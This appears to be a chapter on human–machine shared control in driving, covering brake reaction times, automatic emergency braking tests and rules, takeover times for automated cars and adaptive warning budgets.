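The human in this game is a computer model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues started with ACT-R, a well-established simulation of human perception and decision-making that works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. ACT-R is too complicated for the search, so they used a learning algorithm that presents it with situations, records its responses and builds a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model had 13 states and 52 transitions, and it distinguished only four levels of time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed.

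The test case was a car following another along a single lane. The machine could accept the driver's chosen acceleration, prompt the driver to look again, or override the driver and brake. The software found a strategy that kept the car behind the one in front all the way to its destination. At one point in the simulation, the simulated driver tried to speed up when the car ahead was too close, and the machine braked instead.

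The guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the simplified 13-state model, which can't represent many things real drivers do. The method includes a loop that runs the strategy against the full ACT-R model to find and correct such omissions, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet used this loop in the case study. They also reported results for only one controller, so they demonstrated the test but did not map a whole range. Still, the approach makes the assumptions behind a bar explicit, so other engineers can check them.

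### From the vehicle to the people behind it

An empty range creates a problem for the consistency rule. If the driver can do 5% of what the situation needs and the machine can do 80%, neither can fairly be held responsible for the rest at that moment, though someone may have created the situation.

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, extend the 2012 scheme to cover meaningful human control, a concept from the debate over autonomous weapons. Its central idea is that humans should keep enough control over a machine to be morally responsible for what it does. The extended model adds autonomy, because an actor whom others influence too strongly can't be said to control anything. It also adds accountability, which should fall only on people with enough ability, authority and autonomy to control the situation.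 Holding people accountable without that ability uses them as a "moral crumple zone", a term the chapter takes from Elish.

The new diagram is shaped like a bow tie, with the critical situation at the knot, the events that led to it on the left and the consequences on the right. Larger layers surround the driver and the machine, from organizations and societies up to the planet. Flemisch and colleagues call the diagram a rough mind map, and it offers no way to calculate how long the ability bars should be. Researchers have started to measure one part of the idea. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data with questionnaires to assess how meaningful drivers' control is when they share the steering with a machine or take turns with it.

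The chapter's example of a drunk driver shows why the left side of the bow tie matters. At the moment of the crash, the driver may be unable to steer safely or do anything else to avoid it. If we considered only that moment, the consistency rule would excuse them. They are still to blame, because they chose to drink knowing they would have to drive. The same reasoning applies to a designer who approves a machine that needs 20% human control in emergencies where a driver can provide only 5%.

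## When is a driver too slow to brake?

Emergency braking is the easiest case for calculating a feasible range rather than estimating it. The task is a single action, and the distance the car needs to stop depends mainly on its speed, how hard it can brake and how soon braking starts. The driver and the machine use the same brakes, so they differ mainly in how soon they start braking.

### The distance a car needs to stop

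During the reaction time t, the car keeps moving at its original speed v and covers a distance of v × t. It then brakes with a deceleration of a and comes to rest after v/a seconds. If the deceleration is constant, the average speed over those seconds is v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is:

d = v t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before the braking starts, so the total is 90 metres. A machine that responds in 0.3 seconds travels 8 metres before the braking starts, and the total is 57 metres.

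If a stationary obstacle appears more than 90 metres ahead, either of them can stop the car. Between 57 and 90 metres only the machine can, and below 57 metres neither can. The braking distance is the same for both, so it cancels out when we subtract one total from the other:

gap = v × (human reaction time − machine reaction time)

Here the gap is 27.8 × 1.2, or 33 metres. Weaker braking, as on a slippery road, moves both limits further from the car but does not change the gap between them.

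| Speed | Driver needs (1.5 s) | Machine needs (0.3 s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 16 m | 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 57 m | 33 m |
| 120 km/h | 119 m | 79 m | 40 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance a car travels before braking begins, but quadruples the braking distance. The machine's faster reaction therefore halves the total stopping distance at 50 km/h, but cuts it by only a third at 120 km/h.

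A car that can't stop in time can still slow down. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the obstacle is 70 metres away, the machine stops 13 metres short of it, while the driver hits it at 64 km/h. At 40 metres, the driver hits it at 100 km/h because the car covers that distance before the driver starts braking, and the machine hits it at 59 km/h. If the loose tyre came to rest 30 metres ahead, a machine braking from 120 km/h would hit it at about 101 km/h.

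The two bars follow from these limits. Only divisions of control at the machine's end of the scale can stop the car for an obstacle 70 metres ahead, and none can for one 50 metres ahead. But this result depends on two assumed reaction times, and the evidence on both is more complicated than the assumptions.

### How long drivers take to start braking

A driver has to notice the hazard, recognize what it is, decide what to do and move a foot to the brake. Researchers usually count all of this as reaction time. The car still doesn't slow down at once, because mechanical devices take time to engage, according to the human factors website Visual Expert.

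The 1.5-second figure comes from reviews of many experiments. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, quotes Paul Olson's conclusion that about 85 to 95% of drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds after a reasonably clear hazard first appears. Olson put the minimum response time at about 0.75 seconds for straightforward situations.

Marc Green's 2000 review identified expectation as the main influence on brake reaction time, according to *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016). Green estimated 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the car's path. At 100 km/h, a surprised driver travels about 21 metres further before braking than one who fully anticipates the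 event.

Heikki Summala objected in the same year that these values ignored urgency. Drivers can respond to a highly unexpected event in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough, but they can take much longer when they have time to spare. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers for Design of Active Safety Systems* (2014) describes a study of drivers who stopped at a traffic light that had turned amber. Those two or three seconds from the stop line reacted fairly quickly, while those seven or eight seconds away took much longer on average because they had no reason to brake sooner, not because they couldn't.

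### Why one fixed value misleads

Markkula and colleagues tested the effect of urgency in real emergencies. They started with recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, truck or bus hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. Most of the recordings came from an American project that had fitted equipment to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers, and the rest came from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa.

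One study measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view. Dividing the vehicle's rate of growth by its apparent size gives approximately one over the time to collision. A value of 0.2 per second therefore means about five seconds remain if the closing speed stays the same. Drivers who had been watching the road seldom braked before the threat reached this level. In 122 such events, 20 drivers braked earlier, 80 braked within a second after it, and 22 took longer.

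In another 142 events, the driver looked back at the road when the threat had already reached that level. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, and the average reaction time was 0.42 seconds. They reacted faster when the situation was more urgent. Some may have noticed the vehicle in their peripheral vision before looking up, which would make the true reaction time longer.

At 100 km/h, a reaction time of 0.42 seconds would give a stopping distance of 60 metres, nearly as short as the machine's. But reaction time in these cases was measured only from when the driver looked up. A driver who looks away for two seconds at that speed travels another 56 metres before looking up.

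In the emergencies where drivers were watching, it is hard to say when to start measuring their reaction time. Often the measurement can't start when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on, because in 59% of the events the lights were on for the whole period that Markkula and colleagues analysed, and in 7% they never came on. Even when the lights came on while the driver was watching, the driver often braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

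Markkula and colleagues propose that drivers brake when evidence of danger, building up in the brain, reaches a threshold. The evidence builds faster when the vehicle ahead grows quickly in view, so the driver brakes sooner. Misleading signs can delay braking. Some of the slowest drivers in the recordings were behind a vehicle that signalled to leave the motorway but then stopped in the lane. On this account, a "reaction time" of 1.5 or 3 seconds mostly measures how fast the situation develops, not how fast the driver's brain works.

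The recordings contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biases the timings somewhat, but they point out that timings derived from the recordings also predict much of the difference between four simulator studies, which don't have this problem. Average reaction times in those studies ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds for the same basic situation, depending on how urgent the experimenters made it. Four averages are a small sample, but the agreement makes it unlikely that selection alone produced the pattern.

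*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026), which combined simulator data with recordings of real driving, found a similar pattern. When an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers began braking about 1.0 second before impact, or 1.5 seconds after the crossing. When they had about 3.5 seconds, they began 1.3 seconds before impact, or 2.2 seconds after the vehicle crossed or came into view. A fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which fits the shorter warning, would predict braking 0.7 seconds too early for the longer one.

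Waiting to respond can be sensible when an oncoming car drifts across the line, because its driver often steers back. In those cases, Muttart and colleagues found that later responses were associated with successful avoidance. Someone who afterwards judges the waiting driver "too slow" knows where the other car went, which the driver couldn't have known at the time.

Researchers have begun to replace the fixed value with models that simulate the driver's response. *Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* tests whether the braking of a simulated driver, driveBOT, changes with urgency as it does in data from real driving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* uses a single framework from computational neuroscience to model which manoeuvre drivers choose, when they start it and how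 they carry it out.

Urgency also affects the braking part of the stopping distance. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers increased their braking faster in more urgent situations. Some took two seconds or more to reach their hardest braking. The formula assumes that full braking begins as soon as the reaction time ends, so it underestimates how far these drivers travel before stopping. For a surprised but attentive driver, 1.5 seconds is still a reasonable planning figure, though it shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular person could have avoided a particular crash.

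### From detection to full braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses a camera, a radar or both to detect vehicles and people ahead. Its software tracks their movement, predicts whether one of them will be in the car's path and estimates the time left before a collision. Many systems first warn the driver, then brake partially and finally brake fully.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle. The system sounds a warning at 110 metres, about four seconds before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond has 68 metres left and can stop by braking at 5.6 m/s². If the driver does nothing, the system starts braking at 4 m/s² when 60 metres remain, and the driver feels the car slowing. Half a second later the system brakes at the full 8 m/s², and the car stops about 5 metres short of the obstacle.

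These distances are invented, and real brakes take time to build up force. But the example shows how the system takes more control in stages, only as the driver runs out of time to respond. If a hazard appears late, as the tyre did, there is no time for stages, and the system has to warn and brake almost at once.

Actual systems take longer than the 0.3 seconds in the stopping-distance example. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten cars built between 2019 and 2022. A dummy pedestrian came out from behind a fence at walking pace while the car approached at 20 or 30 mph (32 or 48 km/h). From the moment half of the dummy was visible, 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before the impact would occur, the cars took a median of 1.17 seconds to reach full braking. The fastest tenth of the runs took 0.88 seconds or less, and the slowest tenth took 1.50 seconds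 or more.

The 1.17 seconds include the time the brakes take to build up force, whereas the usual figures for drivers cover only the time until braking begins. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to start braking would have started, at best, 0.3 seconds before hitting the dummy. The typical system is therefore faster than the surprised driver, though probably by less than the 1.2 seconds assumed earlier.

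The cars differed widely. A BMW iX averaged less than 0.9 seconds, while a Volkswagen Golf took about 1.9 seconds in its slowest set of tests. The systems braked in 195 of 207 valid tests, or 94.2%. All 12 failures came from the Golf, which braked in 52.9% of its tests, and a Land Rover Discovery Sport, which braked in 78.9%. Taylor tested one hired car of each model and suggests that a problem such as a badly calibrated camera, perhaps after a windscreen replacement, could have caused the failures. He ran all the tests in dry daylight and expects the systems to perform worse in bad weather.

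### Why the system waits, and when steering still works

A system that braked at the first sign of danger would often brake unnecessarily, which carries risks, for instance to the traffic behind. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb usually stops there, and a driver closing on a slow lorry may be about to change lanes. The system can predict a collision more accurately as the distance shrinks, but it then has less room to brake. Taylor notes that a system might wait until only full braking can prevent the collision, although the driver could have braked more gently earlier.

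The driver may also be planning to steer. To miss an obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance y. With a constant sideways acceleration, this takes:

time = √(2y / sideways acceleration)

Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, use limits of 8 m/s² for braking and 6 m/s² for sideways acceleration when they calculate which escape paths a car has. At the sideways limit, a car takes √(4/6), or 0.82, seconds to move 2 metres sideways. At 100 km/h it covers 23 metres in that time, less than half the 48 metres it needs to brake to a stop. Reaction time adds the same distance to both.

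| At 100 km/h | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reacting in 1.5 s | 90 m | 64 m |
| Machine reacting in 0.3 s | 57 m | 31 m |

So between 64 and 90 metres, only the machine can stop the car in time, but the driver may still be able to prevent the crash by steering round the obstacle.

The swerve takes the same time at any speed, while the braking distance, expressed as time at the original speed, is v/(2a), which grows with v. With these limits, the two times are equal at about 47 km/h. The last manoeuvre that still works is braking below that speed and steering above it. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis by Brännström and colleagues that reached the same general conclusion.

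The crossover creates a problem for designers who want the system to brake only when the driver can no longer avoid a crash. Leaving aside the system's own delay, waiting that long works at 40 km/h, because the last chance to swerve comes 9.1 metres from the obstacle and the car needs only 7.7 metres to stop. At 100 km/h, a system that waited until the last chance to swerve would start braking at 23 metres and hit the obstacle at 73 km/h. To prevent crashes at high speed, the system has to brake while the driver could still steer clear, so it will sometimes brake when the driver didn't need it.

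Having time to swerve helps little if the driver can't tell which way to go. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom work for Waymo, put 64 people in a simulator at 40 mph (about 65 km/h). After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car began to drift towards their lane 5.15 seconds before it would hit them. Each person faced only one of three versions of this event, so nobody could learn to expect it.

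In one version the oncoming car cut across the lane, and 19 of 21 drivers passed it on the side towards the road's centre. In another it stayed near the centre line, and 20 of 21 passed it on the side towards the verge. In the third it headed for the middle of the lane, so drivers couldn't tell whether it would continue or turn back. In that version 19 of 22 crashed, although they could have avoided the collision by steering towards the centre without braking. Three drivers did that, and two of them then ran past the edge of the road while correcting their course.

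The groups had the same amount of time and drove at similar speeds, but they differed in how clearly they could see a way to avoid the crash. A simulator with a monitor and no motion can't reproduce everything about a real emergency, but the difference between crash rates of 2 of 21, 1 of 21 and 19 of 22 is too large for that to explain. A driver's ability in an emergency includes choosing the right action, which a calculation based on reaction time alone doesn't account for.

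Drivers who react quickly can also brake too late. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1991 simulator study in which Lechner and Malaterre had a car pull out of a side road and stop in the driver's path. Drivers had 2.0 to 2.8 seconds to avoid it. They typically began braking after about one second, much sooner than the standard 1.5 seconds, but 80% of them crashed.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 152 sets the international requirements for automatic emergency braking systems in cars and light vans. The original version, which took effect in January 2020 and was later amended to cover cyclists, requires the system to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h and to brake at 5 m/s² or more. In good conditions, the system must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h and reduce the impact speed above that. If it can predict the collision early enough, it must warn the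 driver at least 0.8 seconds before it starts emergency braking. By Olson's estimate, few drivers could respond that quickly.

According to Taylor, European Union law made emergency braking systems that respond to vehicles mandatory for new models in 2022 and for all new cars in 2024. Systems that respond to pedestrians and cyclists became mandatory for new models in 2024 and for all new cars in 2026.

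The American standard is more demanding, and its timing is less certain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The system has to operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians. In a series of tests at increasing speeds, the car has to avoid the collision altogether.

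Litigation and a regulatory freeze then left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the delay is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

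The agency's reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The trouble at high speed fits the calculations above, because a faster car has to detect the hazard from much further away and commit to braking while the driver could still swerve.

Perez quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The group finds the decision especially puzzling because the same government is hurrying to put driverless cars on the road, and those cars also depend on automatic braking.

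New cars would still have emergency braking during the delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States. The dispute is about how well the systems have to work. The tests that today's cars struggle with are those at high speed and in the dark, where a driver also has the least chance of braking in time.

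### How many crashes it prevents

To estimate how often a system prevents crashes in ordinary traffic, which test tracks can't show, researchers usually compare police-reported crashes of the same models with and without the equipment. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, did this in 2017 and found that cars with a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often than the same models without them. Cars with only the warning did so 27% less often.

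The 27% reduction suggests that many drivers in such crashes had time to brake but didn't use it. The larger reduction with automatic braking suggests that the machine also prevents some crashes in which the driver responds too late or not at all. The difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of those cases, because different vehicle models carried the two systems.

Newer systems seem to do slightly better. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government that pools data on tens of millions of vehicles, reported in 2025 that the systems cut such crashes by 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those of 2021 to 2023.

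The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and depends on the conditions. In 2022 Cicchino found that cars whose systems detect pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

These studies compare many real crashes, which makes them the best evidence that emergency braking works. But buyers who paid extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully than others, and statistical adjustment can remove only part of that difference. Police records also miss many minor crashes and usually don't show whether the system or the driver braked.

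### What it means to say that the driver cannot stop

The calculation at the start gave a sharp limit of 90 metres because it used a single reaction time, but real reaction times vary a great deal. Muttart and colleagues found a standard deviation of about half the mean in head-on conflicts. According to the 2014 paper on collision warnings, the distribution almost always has a long tail of slow responses, and researchers often approximate it with a lognormal curve.

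Suppose that reaction times follow such a curve, that half of drivers start braking within 1.1 seconds and that 90% do so within 1.5 seconds, which is in line with Olson's summary. For a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², the chance that a driver stops in time is then:

| Distance when the obstacle appears | Longest reaction time that still works | Chance that the driver stops |
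|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.86 s | 99% |
| 90 m | 1.50 s | 90% |
| 80 m | 1.14 s | 56% |
| 70 m | 0.78 s | 8% |
| 60 m | 0.42 s | Almost 0% |

The driver's chance of failing to stop in time rises from 1% to 92% as the available distance shrinks by 30 metres, which the car covers in just over a second. Drivers need about 102 metres to succeed 99% of the time, and 79 metres to succeed 50% of the time. At 80 metres, more than half of drivers can stop, but it would be reckless to rely on any given driver to do so.

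The real curve is probably less steep, because drivers react faster when the danger is more urgent. A driver's chance at any given distance is also better if they expect trouble and worse if they are looking at a phone. A driver who has to take back control from automated driving may need several seconds more. The outcome is certain only at very short distances. If the obstacle is 48 metres away, the car would hit it even if the driver reacted instantly.

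## How much warning does a driver need to take back control?

Someone who is already driving may need 1.5 seconds to start braking for something unexpected, but a driver who has been watching a film while the car drove itself has more to do before reacting. When a Level 3 car reaches its limits, it gives the driver a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a screen.

In experiments, drivers typically steer or brake deliberately two or three seconds after the request to take over. Most need several more seconds to deal with the situation comfortably, and a few take far longer than average to respond at all. The warning therefore has to be long enough for slower drivers, and the car needs a fallback for drivers who never respond.

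### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while its driver watches a film on a tablet. Roadworks have closed the lane ahead, and the system issues a takeover request. The times below are invented, but the order of events is plausible.

| Time after the request | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| 0.7 s | Looks up |
| 1.6 s | Puts the tablet down |
| 2.2 s | Has hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake |
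| 2.7 s | Brakes gently, the first deliberate input |
| 5 s | Has checked the mirrors and seen a lorry in the next lane |
| 9 s | Is driving steadily in the next lane, behind the lorry |

The order can vary. Another driver might see the lorry before touching the brake, or start to change lanes without having seen it.

Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, divide taking back control into phases in which the driver perceives the request, suspends the other activity and then takes over. Suspending an activity is partly mental, since a driver can put down a tablet and still be thinking about the film on it. They call the handover "sufficient" once the driver can physically steer and control the speed, and "full" once the driver also understands the traffic situation.

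Takeover time ends much earlier than full handover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure it from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel. Some instead measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so two published "takeover times" may cover different intervals. Liang and colleagues left those studies out of their analysis, partly because the time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between scenarios. That movement seems to be largely a reflex.

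### Why the first input is not control

The driver's first input shows that they have acted, but not that they have understood the scene. A driver who swerves out of the closed lane at 2.7 seconds without having seen the lorry has a good takeover time but may still crash.

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, ask how drivers who aren't watching the road can know what action a takeover requires. A takeover request signals that something is wrong, but often not whether to brake, steer or carry on. The driver has to work that out from a scene they last looked at minutes ago.

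Takeover time can be a misleading measure of success. Drivers who get very little warning respond sooner but perform worse because some of them overreact, so a fast response may be a sign of panic.

Drivers also need time after the first input. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) note in *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control* that previous takeover studies concluded that drivers need a transition period to stabilize the vehicle. The end of that period is hard to define. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest checking whether the driver has scanned the road and mirrors, or is making small, steady corrections to steering and speed, but they left the exact threshold for stable driving to later work.

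### How long drivers take to respond

The main figures on takeover time come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarize. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Takeover times recorded on real roads are much shorter than those in simulators. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers in 2019. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that simulator results may not carry over to real cars. However, the difference may come from the drivers' attention rather than the simulators themselves, because people who test automated cars for a manufacturer are usually watching the road, while many simulator experiments deliberately distract the driver. The simulator figures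 are probably the better guide for an owner who is watching a film.

Drivers take longer to take back control in dense traffic. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation made little difference in that experiment. The type of signal also matters. In another experiment, drivers who were on the phone responded after 2.56 seconds to a visual signal alone and after 2.11 seconds when the car added a sound.

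The evidence on age is mixed. One study found that after reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds to resume control and younger drivers took 3.61 seconds, but the experiment on traffic density found no significant difference between age groups. Liang and colleagues counted 23 factors that affect takeover time, from road conditions to fatigue and trust in the automation. Many of these factors vary together, so the effect of any one is hard to measure.

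### Why the average fails slow drivers

Takeover times, like ordinary reaction times, have a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow responses. These responses raise the average, but a designer cannot tell from the average how slow the slowest drivers are.

Suppose that a group of drivers has an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of about half that, which is typical of several experiments in the review. If the times follow a lognormal curve, half of the drivers respond within 2.4 seconds. The rest of the distribution looks like this:

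| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet made a deliberate input |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the average) | 40% |
| 5 s | 7% |
| 7 s | 1.6% |
| 10 s | 0.2% |

A car that allowed only the average time would reach its limit with 40% of these drivers still not steering or braking. At 7 seconds the failure rate is 1.6%, or about one takeover in 60. If a million cars each made one request a day, 16,000 drivers a day would not have responded within that time. For this reason, Wintersberger and colleagues recommend reporting a high percentile or the maximum takeover time as well as the average.

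The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve, and experiments measure its tail worst. An experiment with 50 people provides little evidence about an event that happens once in 500 takeovers. Volunteers in a simulator also know that researchers are watching, so few are likely to be asleep.

### Adding a buffer

A driver needs time to act after the first input as well as time to reach it. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget, which runs from the request to the point where the automation can no longer cope, as a sum:

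time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after takeover for braking, changing lanes or understanding the scene. A suitable length was estimated by subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten studies. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, which gives a budget of 8.65 seconds.

The 6-second average buffer is a rough estimate, not accurate to the nearest second. Eight of the ten studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, so the average partly reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to try. Excluding the one study that recommended 15 seconds lowers the average buffer to about 5.3 seconds. The average still supports the view that the buffer should be about twice the takeover time.

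A budget of 8.65 seconds can lead to very different outcomes for a typical driver and a slow one. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane 240 metres ahead and the car continues at 100 km/h until the driver's first input.

| | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.65 s | 7 s |
| Distance travelled before the first input | 74 m | 194 m |
| Buffer | 6 s | 1.65 s |
| Distance left | 167 m | 46 m |

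The typical driver has room to check the mirrors and change lanes. The slow driver needs 48 metres to stop, even when braking hard on a dry road, but has only 46. They could still swerve around the obstacle, but only into a lane they may not have checked.

To give the slow driver a 6-second buffer as well, the car would have to issue the request 13 seconds (361 metres) before the obstacle. The typical driver would then have more than 10 seconds to spare.

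### Can the warning come too early?

Some of the evidence suggests that a longer warning can do harm. Huang and Pitts (2022, cited by Liang and colleagues) warned that drivers who look up and see nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Wan and Wu tested warnings of 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable. Beyond a certain point, extra time did not significantly improve safety. Tanshi and Söffker considered 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

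Liang and colleagues combine these findings into a curve shaped like an upside-down U. The outcome of a takeover improves as the driver gets more warning, peaks, and then slowly declines. They based the curve on a qualitative reading of the literature, so it has no numbers, but they describe experiments that could supply them.

The two sides of the curve do not have equally strong support. Drivers can crash when the time budget is too short, while the reported problems with an overly long budget are mostly inefficiency, annoyance and a risk of inattention. In one study, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. If a designer has to choose between a few seconds too many and a few too few, the evidence favours too many, provided that the car gives the driver the reason for the request.

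Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond to 3.47 seconds when they had 11. If a car measures how long its driver takes and then adds a buffer, the driver may respond more slowly next time, much as drivers brake later for an amber light when they have time to spare.

### Fitting the budget to the driver

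Most researchers have used fixed time budgets. In 2013 Gold and colleagues tested budgets of 5 and 7 seconds, and 7 seconds became a common choice for later experiments, although Gold and colleagues had noted that drivers were still poorly aware of the situation with 7 seconds. A single value will be too short for some takeovers or unnecessarily long for others. The alternative is an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will take in the current situation and adds a buffer.

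Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find out how long the buffer should be. They put 57 people, aged 18 to 72, in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the participant tracked the position of a blue box on a screen. In the harder versions, the participant had to remember where the box had been one or two steps earlier.

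After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" warned of a crash 7 seconds ahead. The participant had to take control, move into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the original lane. Each participant did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the task. After each takeover, they rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

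No driver crashed, but denser traffic made every measure worse, including braking, steering, the closest approach to the crash and the drivers' own ratings. The harder memory tasks affected only some of them. Takeovers that left a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had the best results. Drivers braked more gently than with shorter buffers and perceived almost no risk, though they generally wanted more than 7 seconds in total.

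Drivers who had responded within 3 seconds typically wanted a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30 seconds. Liang and colleagues turned these two values into a rule:

- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

The rule gives a budget of 9.0 seconds for a driver who takes 2.65 seconds and 12.3 seconds for one who takes 7. Its average error in matching drivers' preferred budgets was 13% lower than that of the fixed 7-second budget.

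This result is weaker evidence for adaptive budgets than it may appear. The budget in the experiment was always 7 seconds, and the buffer was the time left after the driver responded, so a driver with a 6-second buffer had responded in one second. That driver may have done well because they were alert or the scene was easy, and giving a slow driver the same buffer might not have the same effect. Since no driver could have a buffer longer than 7 seconds, the experiment also can't show where extra time stops helping.

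The comparison with the fixed budget has a similar problem. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have matched their preferences about as well, but Liang and colleagues did not test one. Oddly, the rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets 8.4.

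Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive budget. They also limit the idea to situations that develop slowly enough for the car to adjust when it requests a takeover, which excludes another car suddenly cutting in. An adaptive budget also depends on predicting the takeover time before the request, for example from where the driver is looking, and an error in that prediction uses up part of the buffer.

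### When nobody takes over

A driver who has fainted cannot take back control, however much warning the car gives. The car therefore needs a way to continue safely if the handover fails, and it must be able to detect that failure.

HAVEit's designers addressed the second problem with the same brief overlap of control that they used to guard against deficits. They called these handovers interlocked transitions because the machine gave up control only after clear signs, such as force on the steering wheel, that the driver had taken over.

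If the driver did not respond to the request, the alarms became stronger. If the driver still did not respond, the machine carried out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop and holding it there until the driver took over.

The machine in HAVEit also asked drivers to take over when it detected that they were drowsy or distracted. The request alerts distracted drivers so that they look up and become able to drive, although it offers more control to people who are less able to use it. It also tests whether drivers can respond, and the vehicle stops if they can't. The interlock keeps the machine driving in the meantime.

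The weak point in a handover is how the machine checks that the driver is ready. Someone who wakes with a start may grab the wheel hard enough to trigger a force sensor before being ready to drive. In Wintersberger and colleagues' terms, the machine has then confirmed a sufficient handover but not a full one.

### The rules in UN Regulation 157

The international rules for Level 3 motorway systems include the same safeguards. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but an amendment adopted in 2022 raised it to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

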